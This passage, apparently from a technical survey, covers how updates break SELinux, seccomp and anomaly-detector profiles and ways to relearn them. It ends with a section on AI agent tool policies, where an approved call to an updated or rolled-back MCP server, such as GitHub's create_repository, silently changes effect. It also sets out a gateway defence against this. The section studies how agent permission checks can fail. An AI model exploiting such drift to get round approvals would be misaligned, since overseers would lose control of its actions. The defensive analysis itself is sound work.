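SELinux rules refer to labels, but file paths still matter because the policy uses a list of path patterns to assign each file its type. The package manager consults this list when it installs a program. An executable's type usually determines its domain (the type of the running process), so a program whose path no longer matches the list can lose its label and run in the wrong domain. A new version may also create something its domain has no rule for, and a new kernel may require a permission that the policy does not grant.

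### A new directory in systemd 259

The service systemd-machined keeps track of the virtual machines and containers on a computer. In systemd 259 it also helps to look up their names, for which it listens on a socket in a new directory, /run/systemd/resolve.hook. In November 2025 the release candidate failed Fedora's automatic tests because the service didn't start. Williamson (2025), in *SELinux denies create for systemd-machine resolve.hook with systemd-259~rc1-2.fc44*, found this denial in the log:

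| Field | Value | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| denied | create | the permission the process lacked |
| pid | 921 | the process's number |
| comm | systemd-machine | its name, cut to 15 characters |
| name | resolve.hook | what it tried to create |
| scontext | system_u:system_r:systemd_machined_t:s0 | the process's label, with the type in third place |
| tcontext | system_u:object_r:init_var_run_t:s0 | the new directory's label, which has a general type for systemd's runtime files |
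| tclass | dir | the class of object, a directory |
| permissive | 0 | SELinux enforced the refusal |

The SELinux policy had no rule allowing systemd_machined_t to create a directory of type init_var_run_t. When Williamson repeated the test in permissive mode, a second denial appeared for the socket inside the directory. Anyone who had added only a rule for the directory would have hit the second denial at the next start, much as Ubuntu did with fusermount3.

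The repair went into Fedora's central policy package, selinux-policy, and reached Fedora 43 on 12 March 2026, almost four months after the report. By then the maintainers had merged 15 duplicate reports into the original. The previous systemd release had also caused denials, which Williamson (2025), in *SELinux denials for systemd-ssh-issue with systemd 258*, reported on the first boot of a fresh installation. The proposed repair gave systemd-ssh-issue's files their own type. This takes more work than adding a rule for the general type, but it doesn't give the program access to systemd's other runtime files.

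### A correct label that stopped virtual machines

The program nbdkit serves disk images, and libvirt can use it to start a virtual machine from an image on the web. It originally had the SELinux type bin_t, which most ordinary programs share. Jonathon Jongsma explained on Red Hat's bug tracker in 2023 that nbdkit needed its own type, because the policy could not let libvirt run nbdkit as a bin_t program without letting libvirt run every other bin_t program too.

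By January 2025 nbdkit had a policy module and a type, nbdkit_exec_t, but on Fedora 41 the nbdkit binary was still labeled bin_t. Fedora had moved its path patterns from /usr/sbin to /usr/bin, and a generated module that translated older patterns had missed nbdkit. Martin Pitt then installed selinux-policy 41.29 together with an update to another package's policy. The generated module changed, and nbdkit got the right label. When he installed the same two updates one after the other, the label stayed wrong.

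With the right label, a virtual machine could no longer reach its disk. The denial in Pitt (2025), in *41.29-1.fc41 regression*, reads as follows:

- The permission is connectto and the class is unix_stream_socket, so a process tried to connect to a local socket. The path field names the socket that nbdkit had opened for this machine.
- The source type, svirt_tcg_t, belongs to the virtual machine. The target type, nbdkit_t, belongs to the running nbdkit process, not to a file.
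- Both labels end in c531,c721. Libvirt uses such pairs of categories to keep virtual machines apart. They match here, so the missing piece was a rule between the two types.

Until then, nbdkit had run in the domain of the libvirt service that started it, where SELinux logged violations but allowed them. The wrong label, bin_t, had hidden the missing rule, and Pitt's test passed again when he restored that label. Zdenek Pytela, who maintains Fedora's policy, said his team had no test for this case. He added the rule to the central package, and version 41.31 reached users a week after the report.

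Wrong labels can persist because they often cause no denials. Red Hat Enterprise Linux 10.1 adopted Fedora's new path patterns but kept /usr/sbin as a separate directory. According to Red Hat's *RHEL 10.1 fixfiles replaces /usr/sbin to /usr/bin*, a relabelling tool therefore skipped the name server nsd and left it labelled bin_t. A service with that label normally runs in a domain with few restrictions, so it works and the administrator has no reason to check the label. The order of updates also matters, because a program such as Apache may be installed before the new patterns. Jędrzejewski-Szmek (2024), in *Relabel files under /usr/bin to fix stale context after sbin merge*, made the policy package relabel all of /usr/bin to cover this case.

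### Kernels that ask for too much

In May 2025, a kernel update led SELinux to deny iio-sensor-proxy the powerful sys_admin capability, which it didn't need. This small service passes readings from motion and light sensors to the desktop. Büttner (2025) reported the denial on kernel 6.14.8 in *SELinux is preventing iio-sensor-prox from using the 'sys_admin' capabilities*. Another user could trigger it by connecting a PlayStation 5 controller, but not on kernel 6.14.6.

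The record's class is capability, and capability=21 is sys_admin, which covers many administrative actions, including mounting file systems. The source and target types are both iiosensorproxy_t because the process was trying to use a privilege of its own. The accompanying system call record shows that the service was attaching a filter to a socket and that the call succeeded (success=yes). The controller's gyroscope, speaker and buttons all worked.

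Ondrej Mosnáček traced the cause to a security fix that made the kernel check for sys_admin when deciding whether to protect such filters against Spectre, a class of attacks that leak data through the processor's speculative execution. When SELinux denied the capability, the kernel presumably just applied the protection. Mosnáček said the code should have checked first for the narrower bpf capability, and promised a kernel patch. Pytela had refused to add sys_admin to the policy without a justification, which turned out to be the right decision.

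Twelve more reports had come in by July. Meanwhile, the alert shown to users listed two commands for creating a local rule that would grant the privilege. The service runs as root, so anyone who ran the commands removed an important limit on it to silence a harmless message.

A similar kernel fault affected web browsers more severely. Páral (2023) reported in *SELinux is preventing chrome from using the 'execheap' accesses on a process* that Chromium crashed on every page under kernel 6.6.6. SELinux wrongly flagged the browser for making its heap, the memory for ordinary data, executable. By the next day Páral could no longer reproduce the crash. Mosnáček suspected that the crash happened only when the memory in question ended exactly where the heap began, which varied from run to run.

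More than 30 duplicate bug reports followed before Paul Moore (2024), in *selinux/selinux-pr-20240814*, restored the older test for heap memory. Fedora shipped the fix in kernel 6.10.6. The SELinux alert had suggested a command that permanently turns on a policy switch allowing executable heaps for users' programs in general.

### Permissions newer than the policy

In both of these kernel cases the policy already knew the permission. A kernel can also introduce one that the policy has never heard of. Until 2007, as Paris (2007), in *SELinux*, noted, an old policy on such a kernel denied every operation of the new kind. Paris (2007), in *Ability to allow unknown class and permissions*, proposed a setting, now called handle_unknown, through which the policy chooses what happens:

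- With "deny", the kernel loads the policy and refuses whatever needs an unknown permission. Policies from before the setting get this treatment.
- With "reject", the kernel refuses to load the policy at all.
- With "allow", the kernel loads the policy and lets the unknown operations through.

In the notation used for AppArmor, let D be the operations whose permissions the policy defines. The false denials are (B(v) ∩ C(k)) − L under "deny" and (B(v) ∩ C(k) ∩ D) − L under "allow", where D plays the same role as AppArmor's pinned feature set.

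A status report on Red Hat's tracker shows that Fedora's default is "allow". When a colleague asked what the setting meant, Paris answered that someone could update the kernel without updating the policy and "hopefully" nothing would break.

For example, Linux 5.4 added permissions for watching files, which control whether a process may ask the kernel to notify it of changes. *SELinux errors since update to kernel-5.4* (Ryan, December 2019) includes a boot log that lists dozens of permissions missing from the policy and ends with a notice that the kernel would allow them all. Fedora's policy defined the watch permissions 14 months later. Until then, no SELinux rule on Fedora could stop a hijacked service from watching files.

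Fedora's users lost no protection, because older kernels didn't check watching at all. Allowing permissions that the policy doesn't define is riskier when a permission arrives together with the feature it controls. Szeredi (2025), in *selinux*, added the watch_mountns permission for a new way to monitor which file systems a group of processes has mounted. If a machine is set to "allow" and its policy lacks that permission, every domain can use the feature, subject only to the kernel's other checks.

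"Allow" also postpones false denials instead of preventing them. Once a policy defines a permission, the kernel enforces it, and every domain that needs it must have a rule allowing it. Pytela said he did not bring the watch permissions to Fedora 33 because this might have stopped services in the middle of a release. The sample denials in Fedora Project's *New features in SELinux policy* show that systemd's name resolver needed to watch the root directory and a D-Bus socket.

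The stricter settings also cause problems. A user running kernel 5.4 with "deny" commented on Ryan's report in 2023 that watching would be blocked, and asked whether to allow all unknown permissions or upgrade the policy. Fedora's stricter MLS policy, meant for systems with several levels of secrecy, could keep a machine from starting, according to Fedora Project's *Make selinux policy uptodate with current kernel*. "Deny" is reasonable for someone who tests each kernel and policy together, but "allow" is hard to avoid for a distribution whose users install kernels every few weeks.

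When a kernel changes the behaviour of an existing check, handle_unknown does not help, but SELinux has policy capabilities, which are switches inside the policy. The kernel keeps its old behaviour until the policy turns on the relevant switch. AppArmor does much the same for a profile that declares an older ABI, but an SELinux switch applies to the whole machine.

A recent example concerns memfds, files that exist only in memory. Weksteen's *memfd,selinux* gives each memfd the label of the process that creates it and a new class, so that a policy can control which memfds a process may execute. Existing policies have no rules for that class, so a reviewer of an earlier version, *memfd*, asked for a policy capability, a switch that would keep those policies working. Weksteen's is called memfd_class. Another switch, nnp_nosuid_transition, lets services change domain even when systemd prevents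 them from gaining privileges. Red Hat had to change the kernel, a policy library and the policy itself to offer it, so a switch can take a while to reach users.

### One central policy or many small ones

Fedora's selinux-policy package contains the rules for a large share of the distribution's services. Its maintainers have to keep up with thousands of packages that other people update on their own schedules, and they often learn of a change from the first denial. systemd's developers could add a directory in one release, but the policy had no matching rule until a different team added it.

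Fedora Project's *Creating Own Product Policies* therefore allows a package to ship its own policy module. The maintainer can then release a new rule together with the version that needs it. This would have suited the problem with systemd-machined's directory, which involved one program and its own files.

It works less well for rules between programs. In the nbdkit failure, one type came from nbdkit's module and the other from the central policy, and neither contained the rule connecting them. Brivio (2025), in *selinux*, describes another case from passt, which provides networking for containers. Its updated policy moved the program pasta into its own domain. Podman containers created before the update then failed to start, because a directory they used still had its old label and pasta had no permission to read or watch it.

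Brivio added both permissions to passt's module. Only people with an older Podman, or with containers from before the change, need them. Once everyone has updated and restarted, the permissions will be unnecessary.

Separate modules also depend on the classes and permissions defined in the central policy. An earlier passt fix (Brivio, *selinux*) followed a kernel change that introduced a permission for creating user namespaces. Distributions had already defined the permission centrally, so the "allow" setting for unknown permissions no longer covered it, and passt's module lacked the necessary rule. Removing a definition can be worse than adding one. *Updating security classes and access vectors in Fedora policy* warns that a module which still refers to a deleted class can make the policy rebuild fail during an update, leaving the old policy in place.

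Testers of selinux-policy 41.29 told the Fedora Project that the kernel no longer recognised labels for Podman, passt and several other programs, apparently because the update had disabled those packages' modules. Pytela couldn't reproduce the problem, even with a test that installs all such modules. Negative votes stopped the update's automatic release. The module system also lets a package override the central rules for its own files. The Fedora Project asks maintainers to carry such changes back to the central policy, so coordination is still needed.

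A mistake in the central policy package can affect every machine that installs it. Chromy (2026) reports in *SELinux regression in selinux-policy-42.1.7-1.el10_1.1* that systemd lost the mac_admin privilege after a policy update on Rocky Linux 10.1. Managing services began to fail, and going back to the previous policy package fixed the problem. This is one user's report, but the denial affected systemd, on which nearly every other service depends.

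### Local rules that outlive the fault

While they wait for a fix to the official policy, administrators can install a small local module. The Fedora Project's instructions for the watch denials end with a command to remove that module once the official policy includes the rule. Administrators can easily forget this step, because by then everything works and updates to selinux-policy don't remove local modules.

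At first, the leftover local rule for systemd's name resolver only duplicates the official one. If a later version of the resolver stops watching the root directory and Fedora withdraws its rule, the local copy will still grant the permission. A local sys_admin rule for iio-sensor-proxy is unnecessary from the start, since the service worked without it, and the rule would remain even after a corrected kernel stopped checking for the privilege.

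## Relearning a profile after an update

Adding a local rule gets a service running again, but it only makes the profile longer. An administrator can also record the new version's behavior from scratch, merge a new recording with the old profile, compute a profile from the program's code, or adapt the old profile using the differences between the two versions.

Version 2 of the constructed file-copying program adds fsync and replaces rename with renameat2. Suppose the disk once filled up under version 1, and the administrator then added unlink to the old profile, L, by hand. After the update, the administrator records a few ordinary runs of version 2 with plenty of free space and gets a new list, R.

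| Method | What goes in | What comes out | fsync, renameat2 (new) | rename (no longer needed) | unlink (rarely needed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Record again | new version, a workload | R | permitted | removed | lost |
| Add rules from denials | L, the denial log | L plus the logged calls | permitted after the first denial | stays | stays |
| Merge | L and R | L ∪ R | permitted | stays | stays |
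| Recompute from code | new version and its libraries | every call the analysis can reach | permitted | removed, unless other code uses it | permitted |
| Adapt by difference | old model, both versions | a corrected model | permitted | removed | stays |

Recording the profile again removes the false denials and the surplus permission that came with the update, but it also discards the rule for unlink, so the next full disk will cause the same failure as before. Merging the new recording into the old profile keeps both unlink and rename, but an administrator who merges after every update ends up with permissions for every version the program has had. One remedy is to note when each permission last appeared in a recording and review any that have not appeared for about a year.

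### Recording tools for containers

Two open-source tools produce such recordings for containers. One, oci-seccomp-bpf-hook, works with Podman. It attaches a tracing program to the kernel, collects the names of the system calls a container makes and writes them to a seccomp profile. If the user names only an output file, the result is R. If the user also supplies an existing profile as input, the tool adds the new calls to it, which gives L ∪ R.

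The Security Profiles Operator records profiles in Kubernetes, a system that runs containers across many machines. The administrator selects containers by label, runs the workload, and gets a profile for each container. Identical copies of a service may handle different requests, so their recordings can differ, and the Operator can merge them. Because these recordings all come from one version, merging them improves coverage without keeping permissions from older releases.

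The operator also lets a profile build on a base profile, such as one that lists the system calls a particular version of runc needs to start a container. After a runc update, the administrator changes one base profile instead of every profile on the cluster. This could have shortened the repair in November 2025, when the new runc called openat2 under filters that did not list it.

### Adding rules while the service runs

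Adding rules from denials needs the least preparation, because ordinary use supplies the workload. But users also suffer the failures, unless the profile is in a logging mode. Pancholi and colleagues automated this method for small cloud services and added a check on each new permission. Their system, Timeloops, can start with an empty list:

1. The service makes an unlisted call, and the kernel kills it.
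2. A controller starts a second copy of the service with the same list. This copy contains extra checks for memory errors, such as writing past the end of a buffer.
3. The client sends its request again, and the checked copy handles it.
4. If the copy reaches the unlisted call without a memory error, the controller adds the call to the list and restarts the normal service. If a check stops the copy first, the controller treats the request as an attack.

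Pancholi and colleagues say such checks add 70% to 300% to running time, which is too much for constant use, so Timeloops runs them only after a violation. Its lists also stayed short, while those from a leading static analysis tool were 32.7% larger.

With Timeloops, the service still stops at least once for every new call after an update. Clients must also be able to repeat a request safely, which they can do when fetching a page but not when making a payment that has no protection against duplicates. Timeloops only adds calls to the profile, so it removes false denials but leaves surplus permissions in place.

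### Recomputing from the code

Code analysis can find system calls that no test triggers. Chestnut, a tool by Canella and colleagues, works on C source code or on a finished binary. In a binary, it looks for each instruction that makes a system call, works backwards to find the call's number, and follows the internal function calls that lead there. For a library, this yields a table of the system calls that each function it offers can lead to. Chestnut then builds a program's profile from the entries for the functions that the program uses.

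This approach suits library updates well. Analysing the C library took about 45 seconds, compared with 277 for Nginx and 643 for FFmpeg. When glibc 2.26 switched its open() function from the open system call to openat, reanalysing glibc once would have corrected the table's entry for open(). The tool could then have rebuilt every program's profile from the table without anyone running the programs.

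The drawback is that binary analysis permits extra system calls. Chestnut's analysis allowed 106 for Nginx, of which the tests used 51, and 91 for FFmpeg, of which they used 27. It also missed 13 calls for the database SQLite and four for Nginx, which tracing had to add. The researchers attribute these omissions to gaps in their prototype. The commands git-diff and git-log failed until tracing added the calls made by the helper programs they start, because a child process inherits its parent's filter. Chestnut can also use tracing to remove calls that never occurred, but the profile then leaves out any needed call that the recording missed.

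*Shrinking the Kernel Attack Surface Through Static and Dynamic Syscall Limitation* (Zhan, Yu and colleagues, 2025) reports an even wider gap. For 100 common programs, the analysis permitted 87 calls on average, while traced runs used 14. The paper's system allows the traced calls and checks each of the others the first time it occurs. A kernel module reads the return addresses on the program's stack, which record the functions the program is currently in, and approves the call only if they match a path that the analysis found. All 100 programs worked, with about 1% overhead. MySQL triggered the most checks, with seven.

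This precision ties the system to one build of glibc. Zhan and colleagues analysed version 2.31, so their results don't include glibc 2.33's use of faccessat2 or 2.34's use of clone3. The module also needs the address of every glibc function, and the researchers recommend a custom-compiled glibc so that attackers can't predict those addresses. Each security update to glibc would therefore require a new build and a new analysis. A kernel update could also break the module because it replaces entries in the kernel's system call table.

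### Adapting the old model to a patch

In *Automatically Adapting a Trained Anomaly Detector to Software Patches* (2009), Li, Gao and Reiter tried to reuse what the detector had learned from the old recording. They wanted to avoid recording again because it requires an attack-free environment that otherwise matches the real one as closely as possible in configuration, files and usage. An organisation that uses a program in several settings needs several such environments.

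Their software is an anomaly detector, which raises an alarm instead of refusing a call, so its equivalent of a false denial is a false alarm. It learns a graph instead of a list. Each node is a place in the program that makes a system call or calls a function that leads to one. An edge joins two nodes if the program can get from one to the other without making another system call in between, and other edges connect functions to the functions they call. At every system call, the detector reads the return addresses on the stack and checks that the program has followed a path through the graph. It raises an alarm even for a familiar call if the call comes in the wrong order or from the wrong place.

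The graph identifies its nodes by their addresses in the program, so even a patch that changes no system calls can invalidate it by moving the code. To convert the graph, Li and colleagues use control-flow graphs of both versions, which contain every possible route through the code. They also use BinHunt, a tool that matches functions and blocks of instructions between two binaries. The conversion needs neither source code nor a run of the new version, and it has four steps:

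1. **Copy.** For each pair of matching functions, the algorithm copies nodes and edges to their new addresses. It copies an edge only if every route behind it is unchanged, because the old graph doesn't record which route the program took in training.
2. **Analyse the changed parts.** The algorithm follows each route through new code and adds an edge between every two consecutive calls.
3. **Refine.** It examines the functions that the new code calls. If a function never makes a system call, the algorithm removes its node and joins the neighbours directly. If the function only sometimes makes one, the node stays and the algorithm adds edges that bypass it.
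4. **Connect.** It joins the functions' graphs, copying the old connections where it can and otherwise using those that the code allows.

In the file-copying program, version 1 reads until the end of the file, then closes the files, renames the copy and exits. If each library function makes the system call of the same name, the edges inside the copying loop remain after the update. The edges read → close, close → rename and rename → exit_group disappear, and the analysis adds read → fsync, fsync → close, close → renameat2 and renameat2 → exit_group. BinHunt might match the old call to rename with the new call to renameat2, because it compares only the instructions in each block and both blocks consist of a function call. The algorithm therefore also compares what the called functions do.

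Li and colleagues prove that the converted graph accepts only call sequences that the new program's code can produce. This limits the surplus, but the graph may still accept sequences that never occur in normal use, since code can produce many of them. They can't prove that there will be no false alarms, because that depends on how well BinHunt matches the two versions.

They tested the method on four security patches. In the table, each cell with two numbers gives the nodes and edges of a graph.

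| Program | Change in the patch | Old graph | Converted graph | Graph trained on the new version | All routes in the new code | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| tar | rearranges a loop | 478 / 1,430 | 478 / 1,430 | 478 / 1,430 | 2,633 / 7,607 | 14.5 s |
| ncompress | adds a check that can print an error | 151 / 489 | 154 / 512 | 151 / 489 | 578 / 1,322 | 13.1 s |
| ProFTPD | adds input checks and logging | 775 / 1,850 | 781 / 1,878 | 776 / 1,853 | 3,351 / 9,193 | 17.4 s |
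| unzip | changes four functions, calls a new one | 374 / 1,004 | 424 / 1,199 | 377 / 1,017 | 495 / 1,490 | 41.6 s |

The converted graphs raised no alarm on the new versions' training runs. Three of them are close in size to the graphs that fresh training produced. The converted graph for unzip has 18% more edges because the algorithm had to derive more of it from the code. Li and colleagues suggest that retraining may be wise when a graph grows this much.

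The alarm test used the same inputs as the training, so it gives little evidence of how the patched programs behave in unfamiliar situations. The times exclude BinHunt's comparison of the binaries, which took far longer than the conversion. Even so, a slow comparison that runs unattended may be less work for an administrator than setting up another clean environment.

The method looks less suitable for library updates. It treats a function as changed if any function it calls, directly or indirectly, has changed. If glibc's open() switched to openat, every function that leads to open() would count as changed. The algorithm would have to derive much of the graph from code, and the graph would probably grow towards the full set of routes. All four patches changed applications rather than shared libraries, so this case was not tested.

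### How often the fit is lost

The graphs trained on the new versions of tar and ncompress were the same size as the old ones, and the graph for ProFTPD gained only three edges. Security patches like these hardly change normal behaviour, and a profile that stores only the names of system calls would probably have kept working after most of them.

Lefeuvre, Gain and colleagues (2024) found similar stability over longer periods in their paper on Loupe, a tool that shows developers of new operating systems which Linux system calls they need to support. The researchers built the same old version of Nginx with glibc releases from 2003 and 2020. Nginx made 48 different calls with the older library and 51 with the newer one. Leaving aside differences between the 32-bit and 64-bit builds, they counted eight new calls in 17 years. Recent releases of Nginx, Apache and Redis also used about as many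 calls as releases from 2005 to 2010. They conclude that supporting an application is "a one-time effort".

The totals are misleading for a learned profile because replacements cancel out. The older list contains `open` and the newer one `openat`, which leaves the total unchanged, but a strict allowlist built from the older list stops Nginx from opening files. A developer can add eight calls to a new operating system over 17 years without much trouble, but each of those calls can break a profile, and a call in glibc can break the profiles of many programs on the same day.

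Loupe's other experiments suggest that a learned profile would need relearning less often if its default error were ENOSYS. Lefeuvre and colleagues made individual system calls return ENOSYS and checked whether applications still passed their tests. Of the 46 lower-numbered calls they examined, 13 could always fail this way, as could 30 of the 46 higher-numbered calls, which are mostly newer. But passing a test doesn't mean that everything works. Without pipe2, Redis kept answering requests but could no longer save its data to disk.

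In *GoLeash*, Cesarano, Monperrus and Natella (2025) present a tool that learns a separate policy for each package in a Go program. They argue that these policies seldom need changing outside major upgrades, because minor updates mostly fix bugs or reorganise code, so the program needs the same permissions. They recommend a new review when a dependency has a major release or when new privileged operations appear in its change log.

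The GoLeash paper did not measure stability across updates, but cites other studies, including one of permission requests by apps and one of how Linux's system calls developed over a decade. GoLeash's rules may also be more fragile than the paper's argument implies. GoLeash checks the chain of packages that led to an operation, so a harmless reorganisation that routes a file write through another package would cause a violation.

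The breakages in the earlier sections fit poorly with the argument for waiting for major versions. OpenSSL 1.1.1d was a bug-fix release, and glibc 2.26, 2.33 and 2.34 were regular ones. FUSE 3.17 kept its major version number, and the runc update of November 2025 fixed security holes. Someone who waited for major versions would have reviewed none of these in advance, and nothing in OpenSSL's change log pointed to the failure. These cases can't be used to estimate how common breakages are, because they are known only because something broke. The argument is also stronger for Go than for C, because a Go program normally contains its own libraries, so a new glibc on the machine doesn't affect it.

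Other software changes faster. Pancholi and colleagues describe cloud services that developers revise too often for hand-written policies to keep up. Maggi, Robertson and colleagues (2009) found that web applications often change significantly, though they studied web requests rather than system calls.

### An illustrative year of relearning

The following figures are invented, except for the rate of library changes, which follows Loupe's eight new calls in 17 years, or about one every two years. An organisation runs n = 40 programs with learned profiles. Each gets u = 6 updates a year, and a share p = 5% of them break its profile. A shared library breaks profiles r = 0.5 times a year, each time for f = 80% of the programs. Repairing one profile takes h = 2 hours, including a test run and a review. The expected yearly effort is

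H = h · n · (u · p + r · f) = 2 · 40 · (0.3 + 0.4) = 56 hours.

No single year matches this average, because library breakages happen only in some years. Repairs after the programs' own updates take 24 hours every year, spread over 12 repairs. A library breakage makes 32 profiles fail together and adds 64 hours, most of them needed at once. If the administrator keeps the rules for the library's calls in a shared base profile, finding the missing rule might take four hours and testing each program 15 minutes, which reduces the 64 hours to 12.

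Recording every program again after each of its own updates would take 480 hours a year at the same two hours per recording, so it makes sense only where the recording and most of the review are automated. But automation makes it easier for a harmful update to get its permissions approved.

### When the update is malicious

Relearning treats the new version's behaviour as legitimate. If an attacker has slipped code into a release, the new profile will permit whatever that code does during the recording.

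Cesarano and colleagues describe a fake copy of BoltDB, a database library for Go. It worked normally as a database, but it also kept a connection open to the attacker's server and could run commands sent from there. The attacker later pointed the version label in the public repository to clean code, so a developer who checked the repository would have found nothing wrong, while Go's download service kept distributing the malicious copy. A profile learned by recording the installed copy would probably have permitted the connection, but it might have blocked the commands if the attacker sent none during the recording.

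The other methods are no safer. Code analysis includes any malicious code it can reach, even if that code hasn't run yet. Li and colleagues' conversion adds routes through changed code, which is where an attacker's additions would be. Timeloops looks for memory errors, so it can miss a deliberate backdoor that works without them.

Keeping the old profile during an update can expose an attack. Cesarano and colleagues inserted five kinds of malicious behaviour into the packages of five Go projects, making 3,265 altered programs. GoLeash, using policies learned from the clean versions, detected 98% on average. If it had learned from the altered versions, its policies would have allowed the same behaviour. An administrator should therefore first run a new version under the old profile on a test machine and investigate why the release triggered each denial.

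### Reviewing the difference and trying it out

A reviewer only has to read the differences between the old profile, L, and the new one, L′. The added permissions, L′ − L, could help an attacker, while removing those in L − L′, such as unlink in the example, could break something.

Some of these differences come from the recording rather than the update, because two runs of the same program can execute different code. To separate these causes, the administrator can record the old version again with the new workload and compare that recording with the new version's. If a program and a library have changed together, updating them one at a time shows which introduced a call.

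A switch between near-equivalent system calls, such as accept and accept4, needs little thought. But if an image library starts opening network connections or launching other programs, someone should find out why before permitting it. Cesarano and colleagues likewise advise manually inspecting permissions for manipulating memory or for privileged access to other processes, which ordinary programs rarely need.

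Review can miss a backdoor if the profile covers a whole process, because one that uses the network needs no new permission in a server that already uses it. When Cesarano and colleagues gave each application a single policy for all its packages, detection fell from 98% to 32%. An AppArmor profile that names individual files might do better, but a list of system call names probably wouldn't.

After the review, a trial in a logging mode can catch what the recording missed. The administrator installs the update and the new profile on a few machines, then enforces the profile once the log has shown no violations for a while. Since the profile blocks nothing until then, these shouldn't be the machines with the most sensitive data.

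Statistics give a rough idea of how long to wait. If N independent requests cause no denials, the true denial rate is below about 3/N with 95% confidence. The 100,000 requests in Canella and colleagues' Nginx trial would put it below about three in 100,000. But rare behaviour often depends on the calendar or the state of the machine rather than the number of requests. A busy server may handle 100,000 requests in a morning without rotating its logs or renewing a certificate. A trial should last long enough to include such jobs, or the administrator should trigger them.

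### Permissions that survive a library change

Many of the breakages came from a library replacing one system call with a near-equivalent. A profile written in broader terms would not need relearning after such a change.

With OpenBSD's pledge, a program declares a few categories of operations, such as "rpath" for reading files, and the kernel kills it if it does anything else. OpenBSD's developers can update the categories along with their C library. However, the declaration is part of the program's code, so a malicious release can declare more categories.

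On Linux, systemd offers named groups of system calls, such as @file-system and @network-io, which can be listed in a service's configuration. An administrator could record the calls a program makes and then replace them with their groups. The profile would still work if an update switched the program from open to openat, but it would depend on systemd's developers adding new calls such as openat2 to the groups, and on the machine running a version of systemd that includes them.

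GoLeash sorts 456 system calls into 17 capabilities, such as reading files or sending data. To support a newer kernel, its maintainers only have to assign the new calls to capabilities, and the policies can stay the same.

Broader permissions can allow operations that a program doesn't need. GoLeash puts clone, which starts a thread, in the same capability as execve, which runs another program, so a package that only needs threads can also start a shell. systemd's @process group covers both starting processes and creating namespaces. An administrator who allows the group needs a separate restriction to block namespace creation, as Docker does.

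Coarse groups also can't prevent every false denial. When OpenSSL 1.1.1d began to use shared memory, a profile that permitted only the groups for reading files and using the network would still have blocked it. Someone would still have had to decide whether a login server should have that access. For seccomp, a reasonable compromise is to permit whole groups where the calls are nearly interchangeable, as with opening files, and individual calls where one member of the group is much more dangerous than the rest.

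## Agent policies after a tool is updated

The kernel keeps the meaning of each system call stable. When an update breaks a seccomp profile, the program has usually started to make a different call, which the filter blocks. An agent policy permits a tool's name with certain arguments, but the tool's developer decides what that request does. If a new version does something else with the same request, the policy still allows it because the name and arguments match.

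The sets defined earlier don't capture a change in what a call does. The call is still in L, the set of permitted calls, and the agent still makes it, so it is neither a false denial nor a surplus permission. Let E(c, v) be what call c does in version v of the tool. Whoever approved c expected E(c, v), but after an update the call does E(c, v+1), and neither its name nor its arguments show the difference.

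### A private repository that becomes public

GitHub's MCP server lets agents use its service. One of its tools, create_repository, has an optional field called private. In version 1.3.0, a call that omits this field creates a public repository. In version 1.4.0, which GitHub (2026) published on 17 June, the same call creates a private one. GitHub made the change so that agents would be less likely to publish a repository by accident.

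The new default is safer, but it creates a problem when a call written for 1.4.0 reaches a server that still runs 1.3.0. Kim and Kang (2026), in *When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning*, reproduced this with the unmodified servers, using a local recorder in place of GitHub's real service. A typical sequence is:

1. The agent's software asks the server for its tools. Version 1.4.0 answers with a description in which private is the default.
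2. The model wants a private repository named project-x, so it writes a call that contains only the name.
3. The call waits for approval. Meanwhile, an administrator returns the server to version 1.3.0.
4. The agent's software sends the approved call. It is valid under both versions, and 1.3.0 asks GitHub for a public repository.

Kim and Kang define a schema epoch as the combination of the tool description that the model saw and the implementation and configuration behind it. They say schema-epoch drift occurs when a tool call written in one epoch runs in another that gives the same text a different security meaning.

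The same problem can occur without a rollback, because old and new versions often run side by side while an update spreads. Kim and Kang put two old and two new GitHub servers behind a load balancer that chose among them at random. Every call that was written for the new version but landed on an old server requested a public repository. In another test, with a made-up tool and the hosted model gpt-5.6-sol, the tool's default changed while 12 calls waited for permission. The server announced the change, but the agent's software kept the old arguments, and all 12 calls had the new effect.

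If the model writes `private: true`, both versions create a private repository. A policy could require this, but only if its author knew which default was going to change. Since June, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has let users write deny and ask rules for particular argument values, such as a rule for one model tier (Anthropic, 2026). A rule against `private: false` would presumably miss the GitHub call, because the call doesn't contain that field.

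Microsoft's MCP server for Azure similarly changed a default. When a call omitted the option for public network access, one test release enabled that access and the next disabled it. In both cases, software that compared the old and new tool descriptions could have detected the change.

Two other servers changed their behaviour without changing the relevant description. An older release of a Git server treated one argument as a command option and wrote a file, while a newer release rejected the same call. An older release of the database server DBHub let a call change data in read-only mode, while a later release refused it. Both newer releases fixed security flaws, so an agent sent back to the old release lost the fix without any visible sign.

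### Tying a call to the version it was written for

Kim and Kang's remedy, formation-consistent dispatch, puts a gateway between the agent's software and the tool servers. It works like this:

1. The agent's software fetches the list of tools. The gateway attaches a signed credential to each one, which identifies the description and the exact build of the server. The software keeps these credentials and doesn't show them to the model.
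2. The model writes a call. The software stores it with the credential from the list that the model saw, and with a contract that says what the call may do. The contract for project-x permits creating one repository of that name, with no visibility beyond private.
3. If a replacement version is already known, a verifier works out what this particular call would do on it. If every effect fits the contract, the software stores that version as the call's only permitted successor.
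4. When the call is due to run, the gateway sends it to the original version if that version still accepts calls.
5. While the original version is shutting down, the gateway refuses the call. Once all earlier calls have finished and their outcomes are known, the stored successor may take over. If there is no successor, the model has to write a new call, which needs any approval that the policy requires.
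6. Just before the call takes effect, a last check confirms that the server has the expected build and configuration.

Each waiting call has a set of tool versions that may run it. The set starts with the original version and at most one successor. Versions can later be removed from it but not added. If somebody certifies another version as safe the next day, the certificate applies only to calls written from then on.

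Kim and Kang tested this rule with GitHub's version 1.5.0. When the software had stored 1.5.0 as the successor in advance, it ran the waiting call in all three trials after 1.4.0 was retired. When the same certificate arrived after the model had written the call, 1.5.0 did not run that call in any of the three trials, though a newly written call worked each time.

This rule is strict, and Kim and Kang accept that an organisation could instead approve any future version that satisfies the contract. Their rule makes sense when the approval covered a particular build, for example because that build has access to passwords. If the approver cared only whether the repository was private, the looser rule seems good enough.

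The third step is the hardest, because the verifier has to predict what code will do. It relies on two inclusions:

actual effects ⊆ predicted effects ⊆ effects allowed by the contract

The verifier checks the second. The first depends on a profile that a person has written and reviewed for one function of one server. GitHub's profile finds where the code reads the private field and records the default. For a call that omits the field, the prediction is "private" on 1.4.0, which fits the contract, and "public" on 1.3.0, which doesn't. If the profile doesn't recognise the form of the code, the verifier issues no certificate.

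### Six waiting calls and 32 releases

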